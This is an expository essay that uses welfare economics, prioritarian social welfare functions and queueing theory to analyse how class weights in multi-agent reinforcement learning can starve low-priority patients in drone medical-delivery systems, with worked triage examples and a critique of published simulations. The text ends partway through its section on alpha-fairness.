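# Priority weights and fairness in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what welfare economics predicts about neglected classes

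## Priority classes, learning agents and social welfare functions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Engineers have begun to apply it to traffic lights, robot patrols and internet congestion. The agents in these applications serve people outside the system, such as drivers, residents and network users, and often cannot serve everyone at once.

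A common response to scarcity is to sort people into *priority classes*, groups whose members share a rank or weight. The designer gives each group a *class weight*, a fixed number that multiplies the reward for serving its members. In *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management*, Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2026) simulate five drones that carry medical supplies to up to fifty patients, each classed as critical, urgent or stable. Critical patients have the largest weight.

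Such weights are harmless while capacity is ample, but under shortage they can shut a class out altogether. Suppose a delivery earns three points for a critical patient and one for a stable patient, and both are equally far away. Every trip to the stable patient then earns the team two points fewer than a trip to the critical one, and if critical patients arrive as fast as the drones can reach them, the drones never serve the stable patient. Engineers who schedule tasks on computers have long known this failure, usually called *starvation*, in which a class receives no service, or almost none, for as long as demand exceeds capacity. A class is not starving if it waits longest but still gets served, or if only a few of its members go without, since any shortage leaves some people unserved.

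Whether a reward leads to starvation depends partly on how the agents learn. It also depends on how the reward ranks different distributions of benefits, a question economists have studied since the 1930s.

### What the agents learn to maximize

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a map from everything the agent has observed and done so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agents' policies together make up a joint policy. After each step the environment returns a *reward*, a number the designer chose to mark good and bad results. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Learning means adjusting the policies to make the average return as high as possible.

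Designers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with γ = 0.9. An agent in a corridor of three cells earns 1 when it enters the last cell, and each step succeeds with probability 0.8. The expected return is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the far one. The agent is certain to arrive eventually from either cell, so the whole difference is due to delay. Discounting therefore also affects how low-priority patients are treated. At the same γ, a delivery twenty steps away counts for about 0.12 of an immediate one, so a class that the drones always reach last will have a low return even if they reach every member of it.

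In a cooperative problem, the whole team receives one *shared reward*, but each agent sees only its own part of the environment. This makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. Amato puts the worst-case difficulty at roughly doubly exponential in the size of the problem, so practitioners use approximate solutions. A trained policy therefore may not be the best policy under the designer's reward.

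The dominant approach to cooperative problems is *centralized training with decentralized execution*. During training, the learning algorithm may use anything a simulator can supply, including the full state of the world and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations and whatever communication the designer allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle that covers many algorithms. In one common version, the designer trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from global information, and discards it after training. A drone in flight may not know how many stable patients its teammates have left waiting. A designer who wants the drones to look after a neglected class would therefore naturally build that into training, above all into the reward.

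### Whose welfare counts

The shared reward measures the drones' success, but the welfare at stake is that of the patients. Research on fairness in multi-agent learning has often focused on whether agents earn equal rewards. For the drones, that would mean something like equal workloads, which patients have no reason to care about.

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agents from users. Its model has N agents and D users, and a user may be a person or a group of people. The environment produces D rewards, one for each user, instead of a single reward. Fairness among agents is the special case in which each agent is its own only user. In the drone system, N is 5, and D is 50 if each patient counts as a user or 3 if each class does.

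Treating a class as one user simplifies the arithmetic but hides inequality among its members. The *service rate* of a class is the share of its members whom the agents serve in time. In a class of ten, a rate of 0.5 means that five people got everything and five got nothing, which the class average does not show. This is tolerable when studying starvation, because starvation happens to a class as a whole.

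The designer has to combine the D numbers into one before an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize it. Most designers add them up. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, object that the policy with the highest total may sacrifice some users. They also reject a weighted sum, because the weights don't let the designer control how balanced the results are. They propose using a non-linear rule from welfare economics instead.

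### Social welfare functions and their axioms

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns a list of individual well-being levels into one score for ranking outcomes. In Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), the analyst first converts each possible outcome into a list of well-being numbers, one for each person, and then applies a rule that ranks the lists. The choice of well-being measure is independent of the choice of ranking rule, so two people can agree on the rule and still disagree about which outcome is best because they measure well-being differently.

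The idea of a social welfare function goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson, and Paul Samuelson took it up in 1947. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) then interrupted its development. In Arrow's framework, the social ranking depends only on how each person orders the outcomes, which doesn't show whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Amartya Sen reintroduced numerical measures of well-being in 1970, and triage is hard to imagine without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* lists the comparisons these measures must support: comparisons of levels (is this patient worse off than that one?) and of differences (does this patient gain more than that one loses?), both within one life and between lives.

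Economists sort ranking rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are constraints on how a rule may rank lists of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) starts from three. Under *Pareto indifference*, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Under *Strong Pareto*, an outcome is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under *Anonymity*, swapping who has which level of well-being leaves the ranking unchanged, so the label "critical" cannot by itself give a class more weight. A ranking that satisfies all three is *welfarist*.

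Three more axioms separate the welfarist rankings from one another.

Under the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, a pure transfer, in which one person loses exactly what another gains, is an improvement if it runs from a better-off to a worse-off person, narrows the gap between them, and affects nobody else. For example, if four people have well-being levels (10, 2, 25, 5), moving 3 units from the first to the second gives (7, 5, 25, 5), which must rank higher. A rule that only adds up well-being violates the principle because both lists total 42 and so rank equally. A rule that adds up the square roots of well-being satisfies it. In this example, the transfer raises the first two people's combined contribution to the score from 4.58 to 4.88.

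*Separability* requires that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the levels of people whom the choice does not affect. The encyclopedia illustrates this with three people, Able, Baker and Rick, and a rule that multiplies the lowest level by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. Able and Baker are at 50 and 100 in the first outcome and at 54 and 90 in the second. If Rick is at 70 in both outcomes, the scores are 390 and 392, so the second outcome ranks higher. If Rick is at 10 in both, the scores are 230 and 228, so the first ranks higher. The rule violates separability because Rick's level, which the choice does not affect, determines whether Able's level is multiplied by 3 or by 2.

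*Continuity* requires that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in everyone's well-being. A rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person's well-being, and by the second worst-off person's only to break a tie, violates this. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because 9 exceeds 7. But subtracting even a tiny amount from every number in the first list reverses the ranking, because its worst-off person falls below 1.

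Machine learning researchers use the same ideas under other names. Zimmer and colleagues require efficiency, impartiality and equity, which correspond to strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this framework and makes the standard objection that a plain sum of returns is efficient and impartial but generally fails equity.

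Six families of ranking appear in the encyclopedia's comparison:

- Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being.
- Prioritarianism first passes each person's well-being through a function g that is strictly increasing and strictly concave, meaning that its slope keeps falling, and then adds up the results.
- A *generalized Gini* ranking sorts the levels from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum with the largest weight on the lowest, as in the example with Rick. These weights attach to positions in the order. A class weight attaches to a label and stays there however well or badly the class is doing.
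- *Leximin* is the tie-breaking rule from the continuity example. Strictly speaking it is a procedure for comparing lists, with no numerical score behind it.
- Sufficientism sets a threshold. Below it the ranking is prioritarian, above it utilitarian, and any gain below the threshold takes absolute precedence over gains above it.
- Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold keeps the absolute precedence but is prioritarian on both sides of the line.

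| Ranking | Separability | Continuity | Pigou-Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficientism | Yes | No | No, for transfers above the threshold |
| Prioritarianism with a lexical threshold | Yes | No | Yes |

Prioritarianism is the only view in the table without a "No", and adding more rivals would not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any welfarist ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, separability and continuity must be prioritarian.

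Most of the proof is in Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. They show that with at least three individuals, a ranking satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability if and only if it ranks outcomes by a sum of the form

g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where uᵢ is the well-being of person i and g is continuous and increasing. Continuity guarantees that some continuous function represents the ranking. Separability then makes it possible to write that function as a sum with one term for each person, and anonymity makes the terms identical. At this stage g could still be a straight line, which is utilitarianism. The Pigou-Dalton principle excludes the straight line: a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person raises the sum in every case only if g is strictly concave.

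The requirement of three individuals matters because, with only two, strong Pareto already implies separability, so adding separability as an axiom excludes nothing. A problem with three classes, each counted as one user, just meets the requirement.

*Maximin*, which ranks outcomes by the worst-off person alone, is absent from the table because it is not welfarist in the encyclopedia's sense. Blackorby and colleagues show that it is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto (a gain for everyone is an improvement) but fails strong Pareto. If one of two people rises from 5 to 9 while the other stays at 1, the maximin score does not change. Maximin also fails the Pigou-Dalton principle as stated above, because a transfer between two people who both remain above the worst-off does not change the minimum. Leximin satisfies both strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton but is not continuous.

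Many of these rankings can also be written as total well-being minus a measure of inequality, which is closer to how engineers tend to think about fairness. Any welfarist ranking that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle and continuity can take this form, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Decomposition Theorem. The reverse does not hold. Someone who subtracts too much for inequality can end up preferring an outcome that is worse for some people and better for none, which violates strong Pareto.

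### Three classes and twelve treatments

A small triage problem, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic, shows what is at stake in choosing among these rules. Ten critical, ten urgent and ten stable patients are waiting. Their class weights are 3, 2 and 1. The drones can deliver twelve treatments before time runs out, and each treatment raises the service rate of one class by 0.1. Write x_C, x_U and x_S for the service rates of the critical, urgent and stable classes. If the drones use all their capacity, then

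x_C + x_U + x_S = 1.2, with each rate between 0 and 1.

If every class had the same rate, it would be 0.4. Eighteen patients go without treatment under any policy. The critical and urgent patients alone need twenty treatments, so the drones can use all their capacity without reaching any stable patients. The example leaves out travel times, new arrivals and failed flights, so any difference between two recommended allocations comes from the welfare function and the measure of well-being.

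Strong Pareto rules out leaving drones idle, but it cannot rank two different allocations that both use all twelve treatments, because one class can gain only if another loses. The ranking must come from the other axioms, and what they imply depends on how a class's well-being is defined.

One candidate is the service rate, which is close to what a learning system already computes. With a reward of 1 for each treated patient and no discounting, the return of a class is ten times its service rate. The other candidate is the class's average chance of survival.

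| | Critical | Urgent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Class weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of survival, untreated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of survival, treated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Gain from treatment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The average chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.6x_C in the critical class, 0.5 + 0.4x_U in the urgent class and 0.9 + 0.08x_S in the stable class, where each x is the service rate for that class.

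Both measures are narrower than well-being in the full sense. Philosophers who debate prioritarianism usually consider well-being over a whole lifetime, but these measures treat a stable patient who has had a miserable life the same as any other stable patient. Narrower measures have a precedent in health policy. Adler and Norheim note that health policy analysts often apply prioritarian rules to health alone, partly for the practical reason that a health agency has a limited budget and is responsible for improving health. The operator of a fleet of medical drones is in much the same position.

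Which class counts as badly off depends on which of the two measures is used. By service rate, any class that receives nothing is at zero, the lowest possible level. By chance of survival, the stable class is at 0.9 without treatment, while the critical class reaches only 0.7 when all its members are treated, so the stable class can never be the worst off, even if it receives no treatment.

The choice of measure also changes how a reallocation is judged. Suppose the critical class has a much higher service rate than the stable class, and the drones move one treatment from the critical class to the stable class. Measured in service rates, the critical class loses 0.1 and the stable class gains 0.1. This is a pure transfer from better-off to worse-off, which is an improvement under the Pigou-Dalton principle. Measured in survival, the critical class loses 0.06 and the stable class gains 0.008.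 The amounts are unequal and the critical class is now the worse-off party, so the principle does not support the move and gives a starved stable class no protection.

The class weights of 3, 2 and 1 don't exactly match either the number of treatments delivered or the expected number of survivors. Someone who cared only about treatments would weight the three classes equally, while someone who cared only about survivors would weight them in proportion to the survival gain from treatment, which gives 3, 2 and 0.4. The actual weights match the survival gains for critical and urgent patients but value treating a stable patient at two and a half times the survival gain.

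## Fixed class weights with corrective reward terms

The simplest way to serve priority classes is to keep the class weights, sum the weighted rewards, and add further reward terms to correct any neglect that results. Medical staff already sort patients into triage levels, so a clinician can look at a weight of 3 for critical and 1 for stable and object if the ratio seems wrong. The curvature of a welfare function is much harder to discuss with clinicians. A weighted sum also suits many learning algorithms, and Calyam and colleagues train five on the same reward. If the trained drones neglect someone, the designer can add a term for that failure without changing anything else.

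Defenders of this approach claim that weights and corrections together can get help to critical patients quickly and still reach the stable ones. Whether that holds depends on how strong the corrections are when the drones can't reach everyone.

### What the weights do on their own

In the triage problem with thirty patients and twelve treatments, the weighted sum of service rates is

3x_C + 2x_U + x_S.

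Each treatment adds 0.3 to this sum for a critical patient, 0.2 for an urgent one and 0.1 for a stable one. The drones therefore treat all ten critical patients, use the last two treatments on urgent patients and never visit a stable one. The service rates are (1, 0.2, 0) and the score is 3.4. Equal rates of 0.4 would give a score of 2.4.

Weights of 1.02, 1.01 and 1 produce the same allocation as weights that are further apart. The sum is linear, so the tenth critical patient adds as much as the first, and the drones treat every critical patient before moving to another class. The weights determine only the order in which the classes are served. If all three weights are equal, every allocation that uses all twelve treatments ties for best, including those that neglect the critical class. No choice of weights makes a graduated split such as (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) the single best allocation.

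The size of the weights matters once some patients take longer to reach than others. Operations researchers have known the general form of this result for decades as the *c-mu rule*, where c is the cost per hour of keeping a customer of a given class waiting and μ (mu) is the rate at which the server completes jobs of that class. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) states that for a single server with random arrivals, if each class has a constant waiting cost, the best policy is always to serve the job with the highest c × μ.

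Suppose a critical patient with weight 3 is a 40-minute trip away, and a stable patient with weight 1 is 10 minutes away. The critical trip earns 4.5 points per hour and the stable trip earns 6, so the drone should go to the stable patient first. A weight ratio of 3 puts the critical patient first only if the critical trip takes less than three times as long as the stable one. Patients in the lowest class who live near a drone can therefore be served before critical patients who live farther away.

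The rule minimizes the total cost of waiting by concentrating the waiting in the lowest-priority class. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) credits the rule to Smith and to Cox and Smith, and notes a well-known consequence of fixed priorities: as demand approaches capacity, the queues of all the other classes become negligible next to that of the lowest class. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) gives figures for two classes, with short jobs served ahead of long ones. When the server is busy 95% of the time, the favoured class waits 2.8 times the average service time and the other class waits 89.3 times. Under first come, first served, they would wait about 20 and 23 times. At 80% load under the priority rule, the waits are only 0.8 and 10.2, so most of the lower class's wait at 95% load is added after load passes 80%.

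In those examples the server still reaches everyone eventually. If demand permanently exceeds capacity, the lowest-priority class starves, meaning its wait grows without limit. This policy minimizes the designer's own cost function, so the starvation is not a malfunction.

Patients also leave the queue, sometimes by dying. To account for customers who give up, queueing theorists use a variant that divides c × μ by θ, the rate at which members of the class abandon the queue. Taken literally, this lowers the priority of those who die fastest, because someone who has left no longer adds to the cost of waiting, so the designer has to include the cost of death in c. Even then, the rule isn't always the best fixed order. In simulations at 95% load, *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) found cases where a different fixed order beat it by 10% to 20%.

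### Other things a weight can mean

Queueing theorists have also found ways to use weights without leaving anyone unserved. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) compares fixed priority with a scheme in which a patient's priority is their class weight multiplied by their waiting time. If critical patients have a weight of 3 and stable patients a weight of 1, a stable patient goes ahead of a critical one after waiting more than three times as long.

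Another method, MaxWeight, multiplies each class's weight by the length of its queue. If trips are equally long, the drones switch to stable patients once their queue is more than three times as long as the queue of critical patients. According to *Fairness in overloaded parallel queues* (2010), when a system using MaxWeight is overloaded, its backlogs grow in fixed proportions, which the operator can set by choosing the weights.

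Weighted fair queueing treats the weights as shares of the service. Raeis and Golestani (2021), in *Distributed Fair Scheduling for Information Exchange in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to agents that compete for one radio channel. They divide the service each agent has received by its weight and prove that the results for any two agents with messages waiting differ by at most a fixed amount, however long they compete. In the triage problem, shares of 3, 2 and 1 would mean six critical, four urgent and two stable treatments, or service rates of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2).

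This weakens the argument from legibility. A clinician who approves weights of 3, 2 and 1 may well expect about six, four and two treatments, but using those weights as reward multipliers gives ten, two and none. Clinicians can easily read the weights, but they need to see the resulting allocation to know what they have agreed to.

### UAV-MARL: urgency bonuses with no fairness term

*UAV-MARL* (Guven and Parlak, 2026) trains drones to carry supplies from depots to clinics on a grid map of Brussels, using a reward close to a plain weighted sum. In the experiments, 15% of requests are critical, 35% urgent and 50% standard, with deadlines of 5, 10 and 20 steps. A delivery earns 50 points, plus 20 if it is critical or 10 if urgent. A late or missed delivery loses 15 points, and an expired critical request loses another 20.

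Meeting a request instead of missing it is worth 105 points for a critical request, 75 for an urgent one and 65 for a standard one, excluding small bonuses for claiming urgent requests and arriving early. Meeting a critical request is thus worth about 1.6 times as much as meeting a standard one. No term in the reward compares how the three classes are doing.

With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the drones had a success rate of 100% at every fleet size. This is little evidence that urgency bonuses are harmless, because the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise. Requests arrived only about once every five steps, for fleets of four or more drones. A mission ended only when the drones had completed every task assigned to them, so a fleet that always served standard requests last would still have scored 100%.

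After training, the average return for ten drones was still about −200, although a single delivery earns at least 50, so many requests probably ran late. Guven and Parlak report success for the whole fleet, not by urgency class, so their results don't show whether the late requests were mostly standard ones.

### CEDA's corrections

CEDA, the five-drone system of Calyam and colleagues, has the same kind of weights and many corrective reward terms. Its formal objective, which has no fairness term, is to maximize the average of the share of patients served and *triage efficiency*, the same share with each patient weighted by class. If the three classes are equally common, single deliveries to critical, urgent and stable patients add to this objective in the ratio 5:4:3. Because the objective is still a weighted sum, it would again give (1, 0.2, 0) in the triage problem. Any protection for stable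 patients therefore has to come from the reward used in training.

Each patient has a timer that starts at 220 steps, whatever the triage level, and the patient dies if it runs out. For a delivery the drone earns

10 × (steps left ÷ 300) × weight,

plus a flat bonus of 12. A further term pays for progress towards a delivery target for each class, which comes to 6, 4 or 2 points per patient until the drones meet the target. A death costs 30 points for a stable patient, 37.5 for an urgent one and 45 for a critical one. With 150 steps left, and patients still at their original weights, serving a patient instead of losing that patient is worth the following:

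| | Critical | Urgent | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Flat bonus | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Progress towards class target | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Death penalty avoided | 45 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 63.5 | 49 |

The nominal ratio between critical and stable is 3, but the effective ratio is about 1.6, nearly the same as in UAV-MARL. The lower ratio helps stable patients when distances vary. A stable patient comes first if the trip takes less than about 63% as long as the critical patient's trip, whereas a ratio of 3 would require it to take less than a third as long. When all trips are equally long, the lower ratio makes no difference because the order of the classes is unchanged.

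Calyam and colleagues also penalize each drone 0.015 points per step for every patient still waiting, regardless of class, and describe this as steady pressure against neglecting lower-priority patients. The penalty encourages drones to shorten the queue, but it falls by the same amount whichever patient leaves, so it gives them no reason to pick a stable patient over a critical one at the same distance.

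Much the same is true of a shaping term that rewards drones for approaching the nearest unserved patient. It favours nearby patients, whether or not they are stable. A third term penalises drones for flying within four cells of each other. This spreads the fleet over the map and makes it less likely that several drones fly to the same critical patients.

Only the *outcome rewards* compare the classes directly. A perfect score for fairness in service rates across the classes earns 50 points. Serving critical patients before stable ones earns up to 50, and a gap in response times that favours critical patients earns up to 100. So of the 200 points available, 150 reward the priority order and 50 reward fairness.

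Calyam and colleagues describe these rewards in one place as end-of-episode scores and in another as computed at every step. The end-of-episode reading is more plausible, because fifty points at each of roughly 385 steps would come to more than 19,000, whereas the total reward levels off near 1,800. That total is not far above the sum of the rewards for forty-eight deliveries and five landings, plus each outcome reward given once.

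### How much fairness fifty points can buy

The fairness measure that Calyam and colleagues report is *Jain's index*, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed in 1984 for shared computer systems. For n service rates x₁, …, xₙ it is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

The index is 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/n when one class receives everything. It can stay high even when half of one class goes unserved. Rates of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.50 give a sum of 2.44 and a sum of squares of 2.132, so J = 5.954 ÷ 6.396 = 0.93. Full service for two classes and none for the third gives 0.67. The index also doesn't measure total service, so three rates of 0.1 score 1, and it doesn't show whether the neglected class is the stable one or the critical one.

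If CEDA's fairness score is Jain's index, the triage problem gives a rough estimate of how much a fairness reward of up to 50 points can affect the allocation. With the values from the table, treating ten critical and two urgent patients is worth 907 points. J is 0.46, which adds 23 points, for a total of 930. Moving one treatment from a critical to a stable patient loses 29 points of value and raises the fairness reward by less than 5. Giving each class four treatments earns the full 50 points for fairness, but the total is only 812.

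The fairness reward would have to be about four and a half times as large before the best split included any stable patients. The best split also excludes them if each of the five drones receives the death penalty and the fairness reward in full. This is a worked example, not a measurement of CEDA. It omits the two rewards for priority order, which would shift the split further towards the critical class, and differences in distance, which would shift it the other way.

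Corrections could still work. A designer who saw these figures could raise the reward to 250. But the right size depends on the other terms and on how scarce capacity is, so a correction that worked in one disaster might be too weak in the next.

### Weights that rise while patients wait

CEDA's weights can rise as a patient deteriorates. Each patient has a survival curve,

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(a × t − b)),

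where t is the number of steps since the patient appeared, a controls how steep the decline is and b how late it comes. The weight becomes 2 when S falls below one threshold and 3 when it falls below a lower one. For a stable patient in the middle of every range, a is 0.035, b is 4 and the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.20. This patient turns urgent at about step 109 and critical at about step 154.

This escalation resembles the accumulating priorities of queueing theory, and it is probably CEDA's most promising protection against starvation, because a stable patient's condition worsens if the patient is neglected. However, it can also reward a late delivery slightly more than an immediate one. The delivery reward for this patient starts at 7.3 points and falls to 3.7 by step 109 as the timer runs down, then jumps to 7.4 when the weight doubles.

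A drone that could arrive at step 100 would thus earn 4.0 points from this term, compared with 7.4 if it arrived nine steps later. Discounting reduces the later reward by only about 4%. The drone loses a full point for each step it hovers, so waiting next to the patient would lower its total reward, but making another delivery first can raise it.

The drones don't observe the survival curves or the thresholds, only each patient's original weight, current weight and waiting time. A network could learn from these three values when stable patients tend to turn urgent. Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that the reward need not fall steadily as a patient waits, and rely on measured response times to check whether this does any harm.

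The shrinking timer also counteracts the escalation. When the stable patient becomes critical at step 154, delivering them earns 6.6 points, compared with 22 for a critical patient who has just appeared.

Li and colleagues describe a related problem in the *generalized c-mu rule*, which ranks customers by the current cost of their waiting instead of a constant cost. If the cost is zero before a deadline and high afterwards, customers get priority only once they have missed the deadline. Their own index uses the expected cost at a future time, which is set further ahead when the system is busier. A drone system could do something similar by basing a patient's weight on the upcoming part of the survival curve.

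All these figures assume that patients start with the weight of their triage level and can only move up. The equation Calyam and colleagues give doesn't ensure this, because it derives the weight from S alone. S starts at 0.73 or higher even for critical patients, which is above both thresholds, so the equation as printed gives every new patient a weight of 1. A typical critical patient would reach a weight of 3 only at about step 21.

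### What the simulations measured

By the end of training, CEDA's drones served 92% to 98% of each class, with slightly lower rates for stable patients. In 100 further episodes, the average response time was 70 steps for critical patients, 79 for urgent ones and 93 for stable ones, so the priority order held and no class starved. These differences are modest compared with the spread within each class (standard deviations of 51 to 59 steps), and many stable patients got help sooner than many critical ones.

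Classes served at equal rates can still have very different chances of survival. Half of the critical patients who received a delivery waited 56 steps or more. By step 56, the survival curve of a mid-range critical patient has fallen to about 0.001, and even with the slowest permitted decline it has fallen to 0.04. For a mid-range stable patient, the curve is at 0.73 at that class's median wait of 86 steps.

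The simulator uses these survival curves to set the weights, but it counts a death only when a 220-step timer, the same for every class, expires. The finding of low and similar mortality in all classes therefore depends on giving critical patients as much time as stable ones. If the survival curves are accurate, the drones were much too slow for the critical class.

Calyam and colleagues also trained four established algorithms on the same reward. VDN adds up the drones' individual value estimates, and QMIX combines them more flexibly. MADDPG and MAPPO train critics on global information.

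| Algorithm | Share of patients served | Triage efficiency | Deaths per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.65 | 0.50 | 4.56 |
| QMIX | 0.54 | 0.57 | 3.95 |
| MADDPG | 0.62 | 0.46 | 5.21 |
| MAPPO | 0.94 | 0.77 | 2.79 |
| CEDA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 2.18 |

With an identical reward, the share of patients served ranges from 54% to 96% depending on the learning algorithm, so a designer who tunes the reward terms carefully can still get a bad result. The three weakest algorithms missed more than a third of all patients, but the comparison has no breakdown by class to show which patients they left out.

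Triage efficiency can't supply the missing information, because at least one reported value is inconsistent with the metric's definition. MAPPO served 94% of patients, so its triage efficiency should be at least 0.84, which is the value if every patient it missed had weight 3 and every patient it served had weight 1. The reported value is 0.77.

It is also unclear which parts of CEDA's reward produced the even service. Calyam and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, but they removed some of the drones' observations and left the reward unchanged. Without the triage weights among its inputs, the trained network served 32 patients per episode instead of 48. Without the timers, it left nearly 14 critical patients unserved. These results show which information the network relies on, but testing whether the fairness terms prevent starvation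 would require retraining the drones without those terms.

There may have been little starvation to prevent in the grid simulation. CEDA did not differ significantly from a simple dispatcher called Nearest-Path in either the share of patients served or triage efficiency. Nearest-Path repeatedly pairs the closest drone and patient, ignores triage, and has no weights or fairness terms. Its similar results suggest that the drones had enough capacity for nearly everyone, so priority and fairness rarely conflicted.

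### Results under shortage

Calyam and colleagues created something closer to a shortage in two further tests. In one, they increased the number of patients and tightened the deadlines, and triage efficiency fell by 26% to 30% between the lightest and the heaviest load. The main text doesn't break this loss down by class, so the overall figure is consistent with very different outcomes. If the drones served every patient at the lightest load, a fall of 28% could mean that 28% of patients in every class went unserved, or that the drones served no stable patients and about two thirds of the urgent ones.

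The other test used PX4, a real autopilot program, to fly five simulated quadcopters. Continuous flight slowed the missions, and the share of patients served fell from 0.97 to 0.70. The share fell further, to 0.28, when each action took effect four steps late.

Here a dispatcher that ranked patients strictly by triage weight, breaking ties by remaining time, served only 17% of patients, compared with 64% for Nearest-Path. The c-mu rule suggests this happened because the dispatcher considers only each patient's weight (c) and ignores how quickly each can be served (μ), so its drones will cross the map for a critical patient and pass several others on the way. Its triage efficiency was only 0.19, so the strict order did little for critical patients either.

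The flight simulation also allows a rough check on starvation. If the classes are equally common and each patient counts at the starting weight, triage efficiency is (3x_C + 2x_U + x_S) ÷ 6, and the share of patients served is (x_C + x_U + x_S) ÷ 3. The first minus the second is (x_C − x_S) ÷ 6, so the gap between the critical and stable service rates is six times the difference between the two reported figures.

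CEDA's triage efficiency in the flight simulation was 0.71 and its service rate was 0.70, which implies a service gap between classes of about 6 percentage points, or 0 to 12 allowing for rounding. The gap would have been much larger if the drones had abandoned the stable class. This is the best available sign that CEDA's mixture of weights and corrections can spread a real shortage fairly evenly. The evidence is indirect because it assumes that the efficiency score follows its printed definition, which MAPPO's score does not, and that it uses patients' starting weights. If stable patients count as critical by the time they die, the same two figures could be consistent with a much larger gap.

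## Concave welfare functions that favour whoever has least

Fixed class weights don't respond to results, so designers have to correct them. Prioritarians give people more priority the worse off they are, so a class's priority rises while it gets little and falls once it has caught up. The objective itself then favours a neglected class, with no separate fairness term to tune.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit with starting the philosophical debate. Parfit borrowed Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can move either to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to the suburbs, which would be better for a healthy sibling. Parfit set the children's welfare in the city at 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the sick one, and in the suburbs at 25 and 9. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 against 30. Parfit's "Priority View" can still favour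 the city, because it gives more weight to a gain the worse off its recipient is.

The sick child's priority depends only on how well off that child is. It would be just as strong if there were no sibling, and it would fade if the child recovered. On this view, a label such as "critical" is at most evidence that someone is badly off.

### Weighted alpha-fairness

To use this idea, a designer has to pick a particular concave function. Network engineers often choose *alpha-fairness*, a family of functions with one parameter, α, that sets how sharply the curve bends. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with weights, which they take from Mo and Walrand's work on internet congestion. It ranks allocations by

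p₁f(x₁) + p₂f(x₂) + … + pₙf(xₙ),

where f(x) = x^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1.

Here xᵢ is the well-being of class i and pᵢ is its class weight. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the weighted sum. In Parfit's case, with equal weights, α = 1 still favours the suburbs (25 × 9 is more than 20 × 10), while α = 2 narrowly favours the city. A prioritarian's choice therefore depends on how much priority they think the worse off should get.

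The best allocation follows from the slope of f, which is x^(−α). A little more service for class i adds pᵢxᵢ^(−α) to the score per unit of service. If this value were higher for one class than for another, moving some service to that class would raise the score. At the best allocation the values must therefore be equal, which means that

xᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/α).

This gives the following results for the triage problem, with service rates as the measure of well-being and weights of 3, 2 and 1. The last column applies the survival chances from the same example.

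| α | Critical | Urgent | Stable | Expected survivors (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighted sum) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 21.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.9 |
| Towards infinity | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 19.3 |

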